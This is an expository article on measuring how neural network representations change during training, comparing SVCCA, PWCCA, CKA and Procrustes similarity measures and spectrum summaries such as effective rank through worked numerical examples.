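# Tracking how neural network representations change during training: singular-value and activation-based methods

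## What is measured when a representation is tracked

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, in response to the input. A layer's activations together are its representation of the input, and later layers receive the input in this form. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights to reduce the loss, a score of the network's errors. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it.

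Researchers who track representations save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at chosen points in training. They run the same inputs through every checkpoint, record the activations and measure how these change. The loss is one number for the whole network, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that examining the representation can reveal more about how learning algorithms and data interact. Even if such measurements can show when learning has settled, that alone would not show what the network has learned, because activations can stop changing without anyone knowing what they represent.

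### From activations to a matrix

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a unit's representation as its outputs on a finite set of inputs from the training or validation data, because nobody could compute or use a list of its outputs for every possible input. On 50 images, for example, a unit yields a list of 50 numbers (Raghu, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*). The lists for all the units in a layer, placed side by side, form the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit.

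Here is a layer of two units and its response to four inputs, with two altered versions that the next paragraphs explain.

| Input | Activations (unit 1, unit 2) | Centred | Centred, then rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6 | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | −2, −2 | −2.83, 0 |
| C | 4, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| D | 2, 5 | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Deciding what counts as a row takes some care in real networks. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, apply each unit at many positions in the image. When Raghu and colleagues compare a layer with an earlier version of itself, they give each position its own row. Language models produce activations for each token (a word or a piece of one), and *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses one row for every token position in a pool of held-out text.

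They also reuse that one pool across all checkpoints and runs. If the inputs varied, a difference between two matrices could come from the data rather than the network. But with a fixed set of reference inputs, every result holds only for those inputs. For example, a layer's response to French could change a great deal while its matrix for a pool of English sentences stayed the same.

Most methods then centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean (3 and 4 in the example) from that column. This removes any constant shift of the layer's activations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes centring as a typical preprocessing step that is not strictly required.

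### Directions and strengths

Each row of the centred matrix X can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. A and B lie far out along one diagonal, and C and D lie closer in along the other. Singular value decomposition computes this layout by writing X as a product of three matrices, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of units. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, meaning how widely the inputs as a whole spread along it. The columns of U give each input's position along each direction, divided by that direction's singular value.

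In the example, the strongest direction weights both units equally and has a singular value of 4. A and B lie at opposite ends of this direction, and C and D lie at zero. The weaker direction gives the units equal weights of opposite sign, has a singular value of 2, and separates C from D. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the two directions contribute in the ratio 16 to 4, or 80% and 20% of the variance.

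Without centring, the top direction would account for 96% of the sum of squares and point almost exactly from zero towards the average activation. The layer would look nearly one-dimensional only because its activations are centred away from zero.

The spectrum is the full list of singular values, or of their squares, in descending order. SVCCA, a method for comparing two activation matrices, uses the singular value decomposition to discard directions with small singular values. Effective rank summarizes the spectrum as a single number that measures how many directions are in use.

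### The trouble with matching units

Two networks cannot simply be compared unit by unit, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues point out in *Convergent Learning* (2015), shuffling the units and moving their outgoing weights with them produces an equivalent network.

Matching each unit to its most similar unit in another network helps only partly. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four reached 58.6% to 58.9% accuracy. When they paired each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in the same layer of another, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Groups of units in different networks often covered the same small set of directions, even though the individual units did not match one to one. Close matches are even rarer in language models. *Universal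 Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. In one medium-sized version, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had counterparts in the other four whose correlation exceeded that of a randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5.

The difficulty remains within a single training run because a unit can change its role, even though the order of units carries over from one checkpoint to the next. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 constructs of the Python language, such as the for loop, through the training of one language model on two trillion tokens, and identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each construct. For all 169 constructs, the neurons in that group were still changing at the last checkpoint. Yet a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the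 activations) identified the construct with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

There is also evidence of persistence in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which reports that over 80% of the neurons that match across models at one stage of training still match at later stages. This is compatible with the evidence of change, because these neurons are a small and unusual minority.

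In the last column of the table, both units respond differently to every input, but the distances between inputs are unchanged. A and C, for example, are still 3.16 apart. Suppose a unit in the next layer used to add the two centred activations, which gave 4 for A, −4 for B and zero for C and D. That unit can get the same numbers by multiplying the new unit 1 by 1.41. Kornblith and colleagues give the general rule: if the activations X change to XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights W change to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the next layer's output stays the same. In a linear network, whose units only weigh and add, the earlier weights can always produce the changed activations. With nonlinear units, they can often produce only some of these changes exactly, though they can always reorder the units.

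Comparison methods ignore certain changes by design, and researchers call each such change an invariance of the method. They disagree about which changes to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Raghu and colleagues wanted to ignore every invertible linear change because a linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that such changes can affect training, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, progresses fastest along the strongest directions of its input. Stretching one direction therefore changes how training proceeds. They would ignore rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but not unequal stretching.

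### Distance and shape

Tracking a representation can measure how far a layer has moved between two checkpoints or what shape it has at either of them. Similarity measures, such as SVCCA and CKA (centred kernel alignment), take two activation matrices and return a score for how similar they are. Spectrum summaries take one matrix and describe how its variance is spread across directions.

A layer's representation can change while its singular values stay the same. If A and C swap rows in the centred matrix, the network now represents A as it used to represent C, and vice versa. The singular values are still 4 and 2, so every summary of the spectrum is unchanged, even though the layer groups its inputs differently.

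Distance measures differ in which changes they ignore. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) treats the covariance of the centred activations as an ellipsoid, scaled so that its total variance is one. The lengths of its axes describe the representation's shape, and a distance between the ellipsoids of two checkpoints measures how far the representation has moved. This distance is nonzero for the rotated matrix in the table, because its ellipsoid points a different way, and zero for the matrix with A and C exchanged. SVCCA and CKA detect no change in the rotated matrix but do detect one when A and C are exchanged.

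Models with the same loss can also have activation spectra of different shapes. Liu and colleagues trained language models of the same design with different batch sizes (the amount of data used for each weight update), tuned the learning rate for each batch size, and compared the runs at equal loss. The activation spectra differed systematically with batch size. This result does not establish whether the difference affects what the models do.

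Weight matrices have singular values as well. They can be computed without data and describe how strongly the layer would amplify each possible direction of its input, whether or not any data lies along it. The activation spectrum instead describes how the layer's responses to the reference inputs spread out. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weight directions with the principal directions of the activations in a block of the language model Pythia. The two were unrelated at the start of training, but after 1,000 updates the strongest weight directions had begun to line up with the activations. The alignment is partial and varies with the type of weight matrix, so neither spectrum can replace the other.

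### Which checkpoint to compare with

Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at each moment of training with the layers of the finished network. This gives an easily read similarity curve that climbs towards 1, but it can be drawn only after training ends. A layer has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so the curve must end at 1 even if the layer was still changing as fast as ever when training stopped. An early plateau near 1 is therefore evidence that the layer settled, while a late rise may only mean that little training time remained.

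A running comparison measures each checkpoint against a recent one and can be done during training, but it can miss a large change that builds up through small ones. In Wilam's model, the share of a construct's neurons that stayed in its group from one checkpoint to the next rose from 0.31 to 0.66 over roughly the first 3.5% of training. But among the constructs on which Wilam tested old groups at the end of training, only 14% of the neurons from the group measured at 84 billion tokens were still members, compared with 5% expected by chance.

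Many training runs save checkpoints at widening intervals, so the change between neighbouring checkpoints depends on both the stage of training and the length of the gap. To separate the two, Wilam compared checkpoints that were roughly equal distances apart, and also measured each checkpoint twice with freshly drawn prompts to estimate measurement noise. Two readings of the same checkpoint disagreed on 16% of the neurons in a group. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 training steps apart, the change beyond that noise was 40% of the group early in the run and 30% late in the run. Without these two controls, a comparison could easily have missed either the slowdown or the continuing change.

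Krishnagopal sums the distances a layer moves between successive checkpoints and divides the total by the straight-line distance between its first and last states. A ratio near 1 means the layer moved almost directly from one to the other. In small controlled networks, this ratio predicted how much a layer would drift if training continued, but the straight-line distance did not. The total depends on the number of checkpoints, so ratios from runs with different checkpoint spacing are not comparable.

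### Three meanings of convergence

A network is said to have converged when its loss or accuracy has stopped improving (performance convergence), when its weights have stopped changing (parameter convergence), or when its activations on the reference inputs have stopped changing except in ways the measure ignores (representational convergence). These need not happen at the same time.

Weights often keep moving long after performance has levelled off. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training on five image classifiers that others had already trained, for ten more passes through the data. The size of each step stayed nearly constant, and the weights kept moving farther from their starting point.

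A layer's activation matrix changes only if weights in that layer or earlier layers change. But those weights can change without affecting any activation, if they change only along directions in which the inputs never vary.

Representations can also keep changing after performance has converged. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves the term for lasting change in a representation without any change in performance, which distinguishes it from learning and forgetting. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) reports a similar effect in image and text networks. After performance had reached its final level, many directions in a layer still differed from those in the finished network, while the directions that had settled early remained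 stable. The paper suggests that the directions still changing are noise the network does not need.

That may be right for their networks, but it isn't safe to assume in general. In Wilam's model, the function passed from one group of neurons to another while performance stayed level. The neurons that currently responded most to a construct mattered until the end of training. On the 16 constructs that allowed the test, removing them raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) more than removing a random set did (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70). Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the neurons that had responded most at 84 billion tokens from the effect of removing random ones.

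Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how a representation can drift in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. The network's output is WUx, where x is the input and U and W are the first- and second-layer weights. Replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U doesn't change the output, and if Q is a rotation, the loss stays the same too, even with a penalty on large weights. Training on one random example at a time continually perturbs the weights. When a perturbation raises the average loss, the gradient pushes the weights back, so they only fluctuate in those directions. No such force acts along the set of equally good solutions, so the weights drift there without limit, slowly rotating the whole hidden representation while preserving the distances and angles within it.

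In that network, performance has converged, but the parameters never will. Whether the representation has converged depends on the measure used. Comparing individual units shows that the representation keeps changing indefinitely, while a measure that ignores rotations shows only the jitter.

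## How SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA compare two checkpoints

Let X and Y be a layer's centred activation matrices at two checkpoints, computed on the same n reference inputs. Each row must correspond to the same input in both matrices, but the number of columns may differ. A similarity score of 1 means the measure detects no difference.

As before, X = UΣVᵀ, and likewise Y = U′Σ′V′ᵀ. Each column of U is a pattern over the inputs, and its singular value is the pattern's strength. SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA differ mainly in how they treat these strengths.

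To see how the methods differ, suppose a layer has two units. At checkpoint A, the first unit separates animals from vehicles, in a pattern u₁ of strength 10, and the second separates daytime pictures from night-time ones, in a pattern u₂ of strength 1. At checkpoint B, the first unit is unchanged, but the second now separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones, in a pattern u₃ of strength 1. The three patterns are uncorrelated. The layer has replaced one of its two directions, but that direction carried only about 1% of the variance.

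### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that rise and fall together across the inputs. With weights w and s, it maximises the correlation

ρ = (Xw)·(Ys) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Ys‖).

The highest value is the first canonical correlation. CCA then searches for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left.

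A singular value decomposition solves the whole problem at once. Any sum Xw equals Ua for some vector a, because every column of X is a mix of the patterns in U. Likewise, Ys equals U′b for some vector b. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so Ua is exactly as long as a, and the correlation becomes

ρ = aᵀ(UᵀU′)b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The maximum of this expression is the largest singular value of UᵀU′, and the other singular values are the other canonical correlations. Morcos and colleagues compute the same correlations from the covariance matrices, after rescaling each layer to have equal variance in every direction.

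That rescaling removes Σ from the calculation, so CCA depends only on which patterns each layer contains, regardless of their strength. In the example, u₁ appears at both checkpoints and nothing else matches, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5.

Rescaling all directions to equal variance also magnifies any noise in those that are far weaker than the others, and Kornblith and colleagues note that small disturbances can then change the result. SVCCA and PWCCA are two attempts to fix this.

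### Cutting off the weak directions

SVCCA, as Raghu and colleagues define it, has three steps:

1. Decompose X and Y, and keep the strongest directions of each until they explain 99% of its variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

Raghu et al. (2017) justify removing low-variance directions before CCA by arguing that many of them are mostly noise in neural networks. They also give an example in which CCA alone falls short. It compares a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain the same 50 directions. The other 150 directions are noise in one large layer and useful in the other, but CCA returns fifty correlations of 1 for both. If the noise is weak, SVCCA keeps 50 directions in the first large layer and 200 in the second. The averaged score is still 1 for both, because it divides by the smaller number of directions,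 so only the number of retained directions shows the difference.

The SVCCA score for checkpoints A and B depends on how the 99% cutoff is defined. The main text of the SVCCA paper applies it to the variance, measured by the sum of the squared singular values. The strong direction alone accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of that sum, so SVCCA drops the weak one and returns 1.0. The appendix applies the cutoff to the sum of the singular values themselves. The strong direction then accounts for only 10/11, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both directions and returns 0.5.

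The average is also ambiguous. The printed formula divides by the size of the smaller layer, which would give 0.5 here even after the variance cut, because the layer has two units. In practice, people usually divide by the number of retained directions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) does this when it defines SVCCA with a 99% variance cut, but for its own experiments it replaces the mean with a sum of transformed correlations. An SVCCA score is therefore hard to interpret unless its source states the variance cut and how the correlations were combined.

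A hard cut can also make an SVCCA curve jump because a direction has crossed the threshold, which may have little to do with learning. If the weak direction had strength 1.01 instead of 1 at both checkpoints, the strong direction would explain just under 99% of the variance, so SVCCA would keep both directions and the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

### Weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the canonical correlations but takes a weighted mean of them instead of a plain one. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a plain mean tends to underestimate similarity because it treats all directions as equally important, although networks don't rely on all of them.

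The calculation begins with ordinary CCA. For each canonical correlation ρᵢ, let hᵢ be the matching weighted sum of the units in X. Rounding errors can leave these vectors slightly out of perpendicular, so Morcos and colleagues first correct them with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes them exactly perpendicular and gives them length 1. The weight of hᵢ measures how much of the layer's output it accounts for:

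αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|,

where xⱼ is the column of activations for unit j. The score is then

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

At checkpoint A, the pattern u₁ has weight 10 and u₂ has weight 1. The correlations are 1 and 0, so PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.909.

All the weights come from X, so the order of the two checkpoints matters. Suppose checkpoint B had u₁ at strength 1 and u₃ at strength 10. Weights from A would still give a score of 0.909, but weights from B would give 0.091. When someone compares an early checkpoint with the finished network, the weights emphasise what the layer represents strongly at whichever of the two they come from. Kornblith and colleagues avoid the choice by adding the scores from both orders.

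PWCCA is also close to linear regression. If its formula used squared dot products and squared correlations, it would equal R², the share of the variance in X that a linear fit from Y explains. In the example, that share is 100/101, or 0.990.

### Comparing pairs of inputs with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two checkpoints without matching directions. It builds a table for each checkpoint, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, in which each entry is the dot product of the centred activations for a pair of inputs. An entry is large and positive when the layer responds to both inputs in the same way, and negative when it responds in opposite ways. CKA measures how well the two tables agree.

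To do so, it multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Up to a constant, this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that was first proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The sum grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the corresponding values for each table paired with itself:

CKA = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)).

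There is a shortcut for the linear version. The sum over pairs of inputs equals a sum over pairs of units, ‖YᵀX‖², where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. This gives

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

For checkpoints A and B, the numerator is 100², or 10,000. Each factor in the denominator is √(100² + 1²), so the denominator is 10,001 and the score is about 0.9999.

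Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different kernel, or measure of how similar two inputs are. The most common alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, decreases with the squared distance between the inputs, at a rate set by a bandwidth parameter. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that linear CKA on centred data equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s.

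CKA and CCA look unrelated, but both measure the overlap between the patterns uᵢ of one checkpoint and u′ⱼ of the other. If λᵢ and λ′ⱼ are the squared singular values, and p is the number of units in the smaller layer, then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²).

Both lines use the same squared overlaps, but CCA weights them equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two patterns involved. CKA is therefore a variance-weighted form of CCA, and unlike PWCCA it draws its weights equally from both checkpoints.

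Kornblith and colleagues also describe a family of measures that ranges from CCA to CKA. These measures add a constant κ to every variance before the rescaling step of CCA, so that each pattern gets the weight λ/(λ + κ). When κ is zero, every weight is 1 and the result is CCA. As κ becomes much larger than all the variances, the weights become proportional to λ and the suitably normalised result approaches CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against intermediate values of κ for exploratory work, because choosing κ from the data takes a lot of computation and the result would depend on the sample size.

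### Procrustes distance, and the example in full

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. Over all rotations and reflections Q, the smallest squared distance is

min ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where the last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Linear CKA uses the sum of their squares in the same place. For checkpoints A and B the squared distance is 101 + 101 − 200, or 2.

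A raw distance like this is hard to interpret without a scale. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports Procrustes distances of 632 to 1,471 for three image networks after their units are rescaled, which are between 23% and 30% of the largest possible values. One solution is to divide each matrix by its norm first. The sum of the singular values of XᵀY is then a similarity between 0 and 1, and it equals 100/101 in the example.

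| Measure | Similarity of A and B | Weight on the weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| PWCCA | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,001 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1.0 | none |

For all of these scores except SVCCA, the similarity is aᵏ/(aᵏ + bᵏ), where a is the strength of the strong pattern and b is the strength of the weak one. The exponent k is 0 for CCA, 1 for PWCCA, 2 for normalised Procrustes and 4 for linear CKA. Because of the fourth power, CKA changed by only one part in ten thousand when the layer stopped distinguishing day from night and began to distinguish indoors from outdoors. Even if the weak pattern were half as strong as the strong one, CKA would still be 0.94.

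Linear CKA can also miss changes in many weak patterns that together carry much of the variance. Suppose a layer has one pattern of strength 10 and a hundred patterns of strength 1, so that the hundred weak patterns carry half of the layer's variance. If training replaces all hundred with new ones, normalised Procrustes similarity falls to 0.5 and mean CCA to 0.01, but linear CKA is still 0.99. A CKA close to 1 between two checkpoints is therefore good evidence that the few strongest patterns have settled, but very little evidence about the rest.

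Mean CCA can also be misleading. If the hundred weak patterns were noise, it would indicate an almost complete change in a layer whose role in the network had not changed. Which score is more useful depends on whether later layers use the weak patterns, and the two activation matrices do not contain that information.

### What each measure ignores

The table below shows which changes to a layer leave each score unchanged. The entries for the first four measures follow Kornblith and colleagues, and those for Procrustes follow *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

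| Change to the layer | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Rotation or reflection | ignored | ignored | detected | ignored | ignored |
| Scaling all units equally | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored only if normalised |
| Scaling units unequally, or any other invertible linear change | ignored | ignored if the cut keeps the same directions | detected | detected | detected |

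Because of the centring, all of them also ignore constant shifts.

A measure that ignores rotations discards all information about which unit responds to which feature. For example, each unit might respond to a mixture of features early in training and to only one later. If the new activations are a rotation of the old ones, CKA, CCA and Procrustes all show no change. A measure that ignores uniform scaling also misses overall growth, so a layer whose activations double in size gets a score of 1.

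Ignoring unequal scaling discards the most information, because it removes the entire spectrum. If the day–night pattern of checkpoint A grew from strength 1 to strength 10 and nothing else changed, CCA would still return its maximum of 1, while linear CKA would fall to 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues found a real example in Transformer networks trained to translate English into German. These networks alternate between two kinds of sublayer, whose activations differed in scale consistently across networks. When activations were taken just after the network rescales each unit, CKA showed this alternation as a checkerboard of high and low similarity. CCA could not show it, because its scores were identical before and after the rescaling.

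A measure that is invariant to both rotations and unequal scaling of units must be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because any such transformation amounts to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation.

An invertible linear change can alter PWCCA because it can alter the weights used to average the canonical correlations, even though the correlations themselves stay the same. For example, dividing the strong unit of checkpoint A by 10 makes the two weights equal and lowers PWCCA from 0.909 to 0.5. The sources disagree on this point. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* argues that PWCCA is unaffected by every invertible linear change because it averages the same canonical correlations as CCA.

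Rotation can also change the weights. For example, if three units carry separate patterns with strengths 10, 1 and 1, and the canonical correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0, PWCCA is 0.875. Rotating the first two units by 45 degrees raises it to 0.897, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over the units. Rotating the other layer doesn't change the score, because the weights don't come from that layer.

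The same paper agrees with Kornblith and colleagues about SVCCA and adds a measurement. Rescaling the units unequally lowered the SVCCA score from 1 to between 0.97 and 0.99, because SVCCA discards low-variance directions before it computes correlations. Raghu and colleagues saw the same slight drop between a layer and the batch normalisation that follows it, which rescales each unit separately.

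### When units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. This holds provided that the rows of each activation matrix are linearly independent (no row is a linear combination of the others).

The proof relies only on the fact that a linear map can send linearly independent points to any points. Take two matrices X and Y, each with n linearly independent rows. Some linear map sends each row of X to the corresponding row of Y. If the layer has more than n units, the rows don't span every dimension, and the map can also pair the dimensions left over in X with those left over in Y, which makes it invertible. So there is an invertible matrix M with XM = Y.

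Now let Z be any third representation, and let s be a similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations. Since M is such a transformation and XM = Y, s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z). X and Y therefore get the same score against Z, whatever X and Y are. When Z is X itself, this means every Y scores as similar to X as X does.

Centring the activations over n inputs makes the rows of the matrix sum to zero, which lowers the maximum number of independent rows from n to n − 1. Any n − 1 linearly independent units therefore span every possible centred activation pattern. With four inputs, for example, CCA returns 1 for any two layers that each have three linearly independent units after centring.

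The scores become unreliable well before this limit. In the earlier four-input layer with two units, exchanging the rows of two inputs gives canonical correlations of 1 and 0. The perfect correlation is no sign of shared structure. Centred patterns over four inputs occupy three dimensions, each layer spans a plane there, and two planes through the same point always share a line. (Linear CKA is 0.37 for the same pair.)

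The same geometry applies to real layers on a larger scale. For two unrelated layers of p units each, with randomly oriented patterns on n inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is p/(n − 1). For 768 units, this is 0.77 with 1,000 inputs and 0.08 with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, at least 537 of the 768 correlations must equal 1.

Having too few rows affects SVCCA less when most of the variance lies in a few directions, because SVCCA drops the low-variance directions before the comparison. More rows help every method. In a convolutional layer, giving each image position its own row supplies many more, but neighbouring positions cover similar parts of the image and so add less than independent images would. When Kornblith and colleagues compared different architectures, they used the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, to help the CCA methods.

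### Too few inputs also inflate CKA

CKA has no such hard limit, but it is biased upwards when inputs are scarce. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). Although the matrices were unrelated, ordinary CKA rose as the number of columns grew.

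They quote an approximation for the score of two random matrices with n rows and with p and q columns, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √(p/(p + n + 1)) · √(q/(q + n + 1)).

Linear CKA is biased upward, so it scores unrelated representations above 0. For two unrelated matrices with 1,024 rows (inputs) and 1,024 columns (units), the score is 0.50, and it approaches 1 only when the columns of both matrices far outnumber the rows. For two unrelated layers of 768 units, it is 0.43 with 1,000 inputs, 0.07 with 10,000 and 0.008 with 100,000. These figures assume that the variance is spread evenly over all directions. A trained layer that concentrates its variance in a few directions behaves like a narrower one, so its bias is smaller.

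The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which compare each input with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both tables and add to the apparent agreement even when the two layers are unrelated. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the diagonal entries' contribution to HSIC shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of inputs.

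The standard correction sets both diagonals to zero. Call the resulting tables K and L, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2·**1**ᵀKL**1** / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3)).

The first term includes only pairs of different inputs. The other two account for centring without reintroducing the diagonals. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and both parts of the denominator of the usual formula. It needs at least four inputs and, unlike ordinary CKA, can be negative. In the test with random matrices, it stayed close to zero throughout.

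The bias in ordinary CKA can create patterns that look like findings. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image networks with recordings from the visual cortex of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, and it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its picture. For brain scans, CKA was only slightly higher with the true order than with the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the scans in their true order.

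The same control takes little compute to run on checkpoints. Shuffling the rows of one activation matrix removes any real correspondence between the two matrices, so the similarity that remains is the baseline. This baseline can also change during training. If a layer spreads its variance over more directions as it learns, the estimator's bias grows, and part of a rise in CKA may come from that bias.

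Debiased CKA is still biased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) report a proof that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and correcting the bias in each estimate does not remove it from the ratio. Xiong and colleagues instead study the distance between the two centred tables, without CKA's normalisation. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, and the error falls as inputs and units increase, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. They do not claim that this distance is better in general.

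Recording only some of a layer's units, for instance to save memory, introduces a different error. Chun and colleagues show that the standard debiased estimate of CKA is too low when the units are sampled independently from the two representations. For two identical representations spread evenly over 300 dimensions, with 200 units sampled from each, their formula predicts a CKA of 0.40 instead of 1. Recording every unit avoids the problem.

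### Cost

Linear CKA takes the least computation of these measures because it needs only matrix products. CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA also need matrix decompositions, which become slow for convolutional layers if every unit at every image position counts as a separate column. Raghu and colleagues found a shortcut for CCA. They apply a Fourier transform to each channel (the outputs of one unit across all image positions), which leaves the canonical correlations unchanged but makes most entries of the covariance matrices zero. The remaining entries form small blocks that can be processed separately. For 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, their rough estimates imply about 30,000 times less computation. The shortcut is exact only if the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the layers wrap around at the image edges, but in a network trained on ordinary photographs, they found that the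 covariance was already close to the required form without the shifted copies. The shortcut is seldom needed to compare two checkpoints of the same layer, because each position can be a row instead of a column.

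## How the singular values of one checkpoint are summarised

Spectrum summaries each reduce the singular values of one checkpoint to a single number, which researchers can plot over the course of training.

Most of these numbers measure how many equally strong directions would match the layer's actual, unequal ones. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial on the idea, calls this number the effective dimensionality. It can take any value between 1 and the number of variables, and it falls as the variables become more correlated.

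### Counting directions

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Rounding errors can turn zeros into tiny positive numbers, so software counts only the values above a threshold, and each of these counts equally, whatever its size. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the threshold for 25,600 inputs is about 0.26% of the largest singular value.

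Effective rank avoids the threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares pₖ that add up to 1. They then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼσⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

The result is 1 if the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and k if it has k nonzero singular values that are all equal. Otherwise it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

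Roy and Vetterli also interpret the effective rank using a theorem by L. L. Campbell. If R independent random vectors each have variances σ₁ to σ_M along M directions, multiplying one coefficient from each vector gives M^R possible products. As R grows, roughly (effective rank)^R of these products are enough to reproduce the full set with an error that approaches zero. On average, each vector therefore needs only as many coefficients as its effective rank.

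Garrido and colleagues applied effective rank to self-supervised image networks, which learn without labels, and called it RankMe. They add a tiny constant to each singular value's share of the total to keep the calculation numerically stable.

Stable rank compares the total with the strongest direction alone:

stable rank = Σₖσₖ² / σ₁².

The stable rank is the reciprocal of the strongest direction's share of the sum of squared singular values, so a stable rank of 1.05 means that one direction accounts for about 95% of that sum. It does not depend on how the other directions divide the remainder.

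The participation ratio lies between the two:

participation ratio = (Σₖσₖ²)² / Σₖσₖ⁴.

It uses every singular value, but the fourth powers in the denominator give the strong ones most of the influence.

The table applies these formulas to two layers from the discussion of similarity measures. The first has singular values of 10 and 1. The second has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1.

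| Summary | 10 and 1 | 10 and a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 2 | 101 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.36 | 89 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | 1.06 | 20 |
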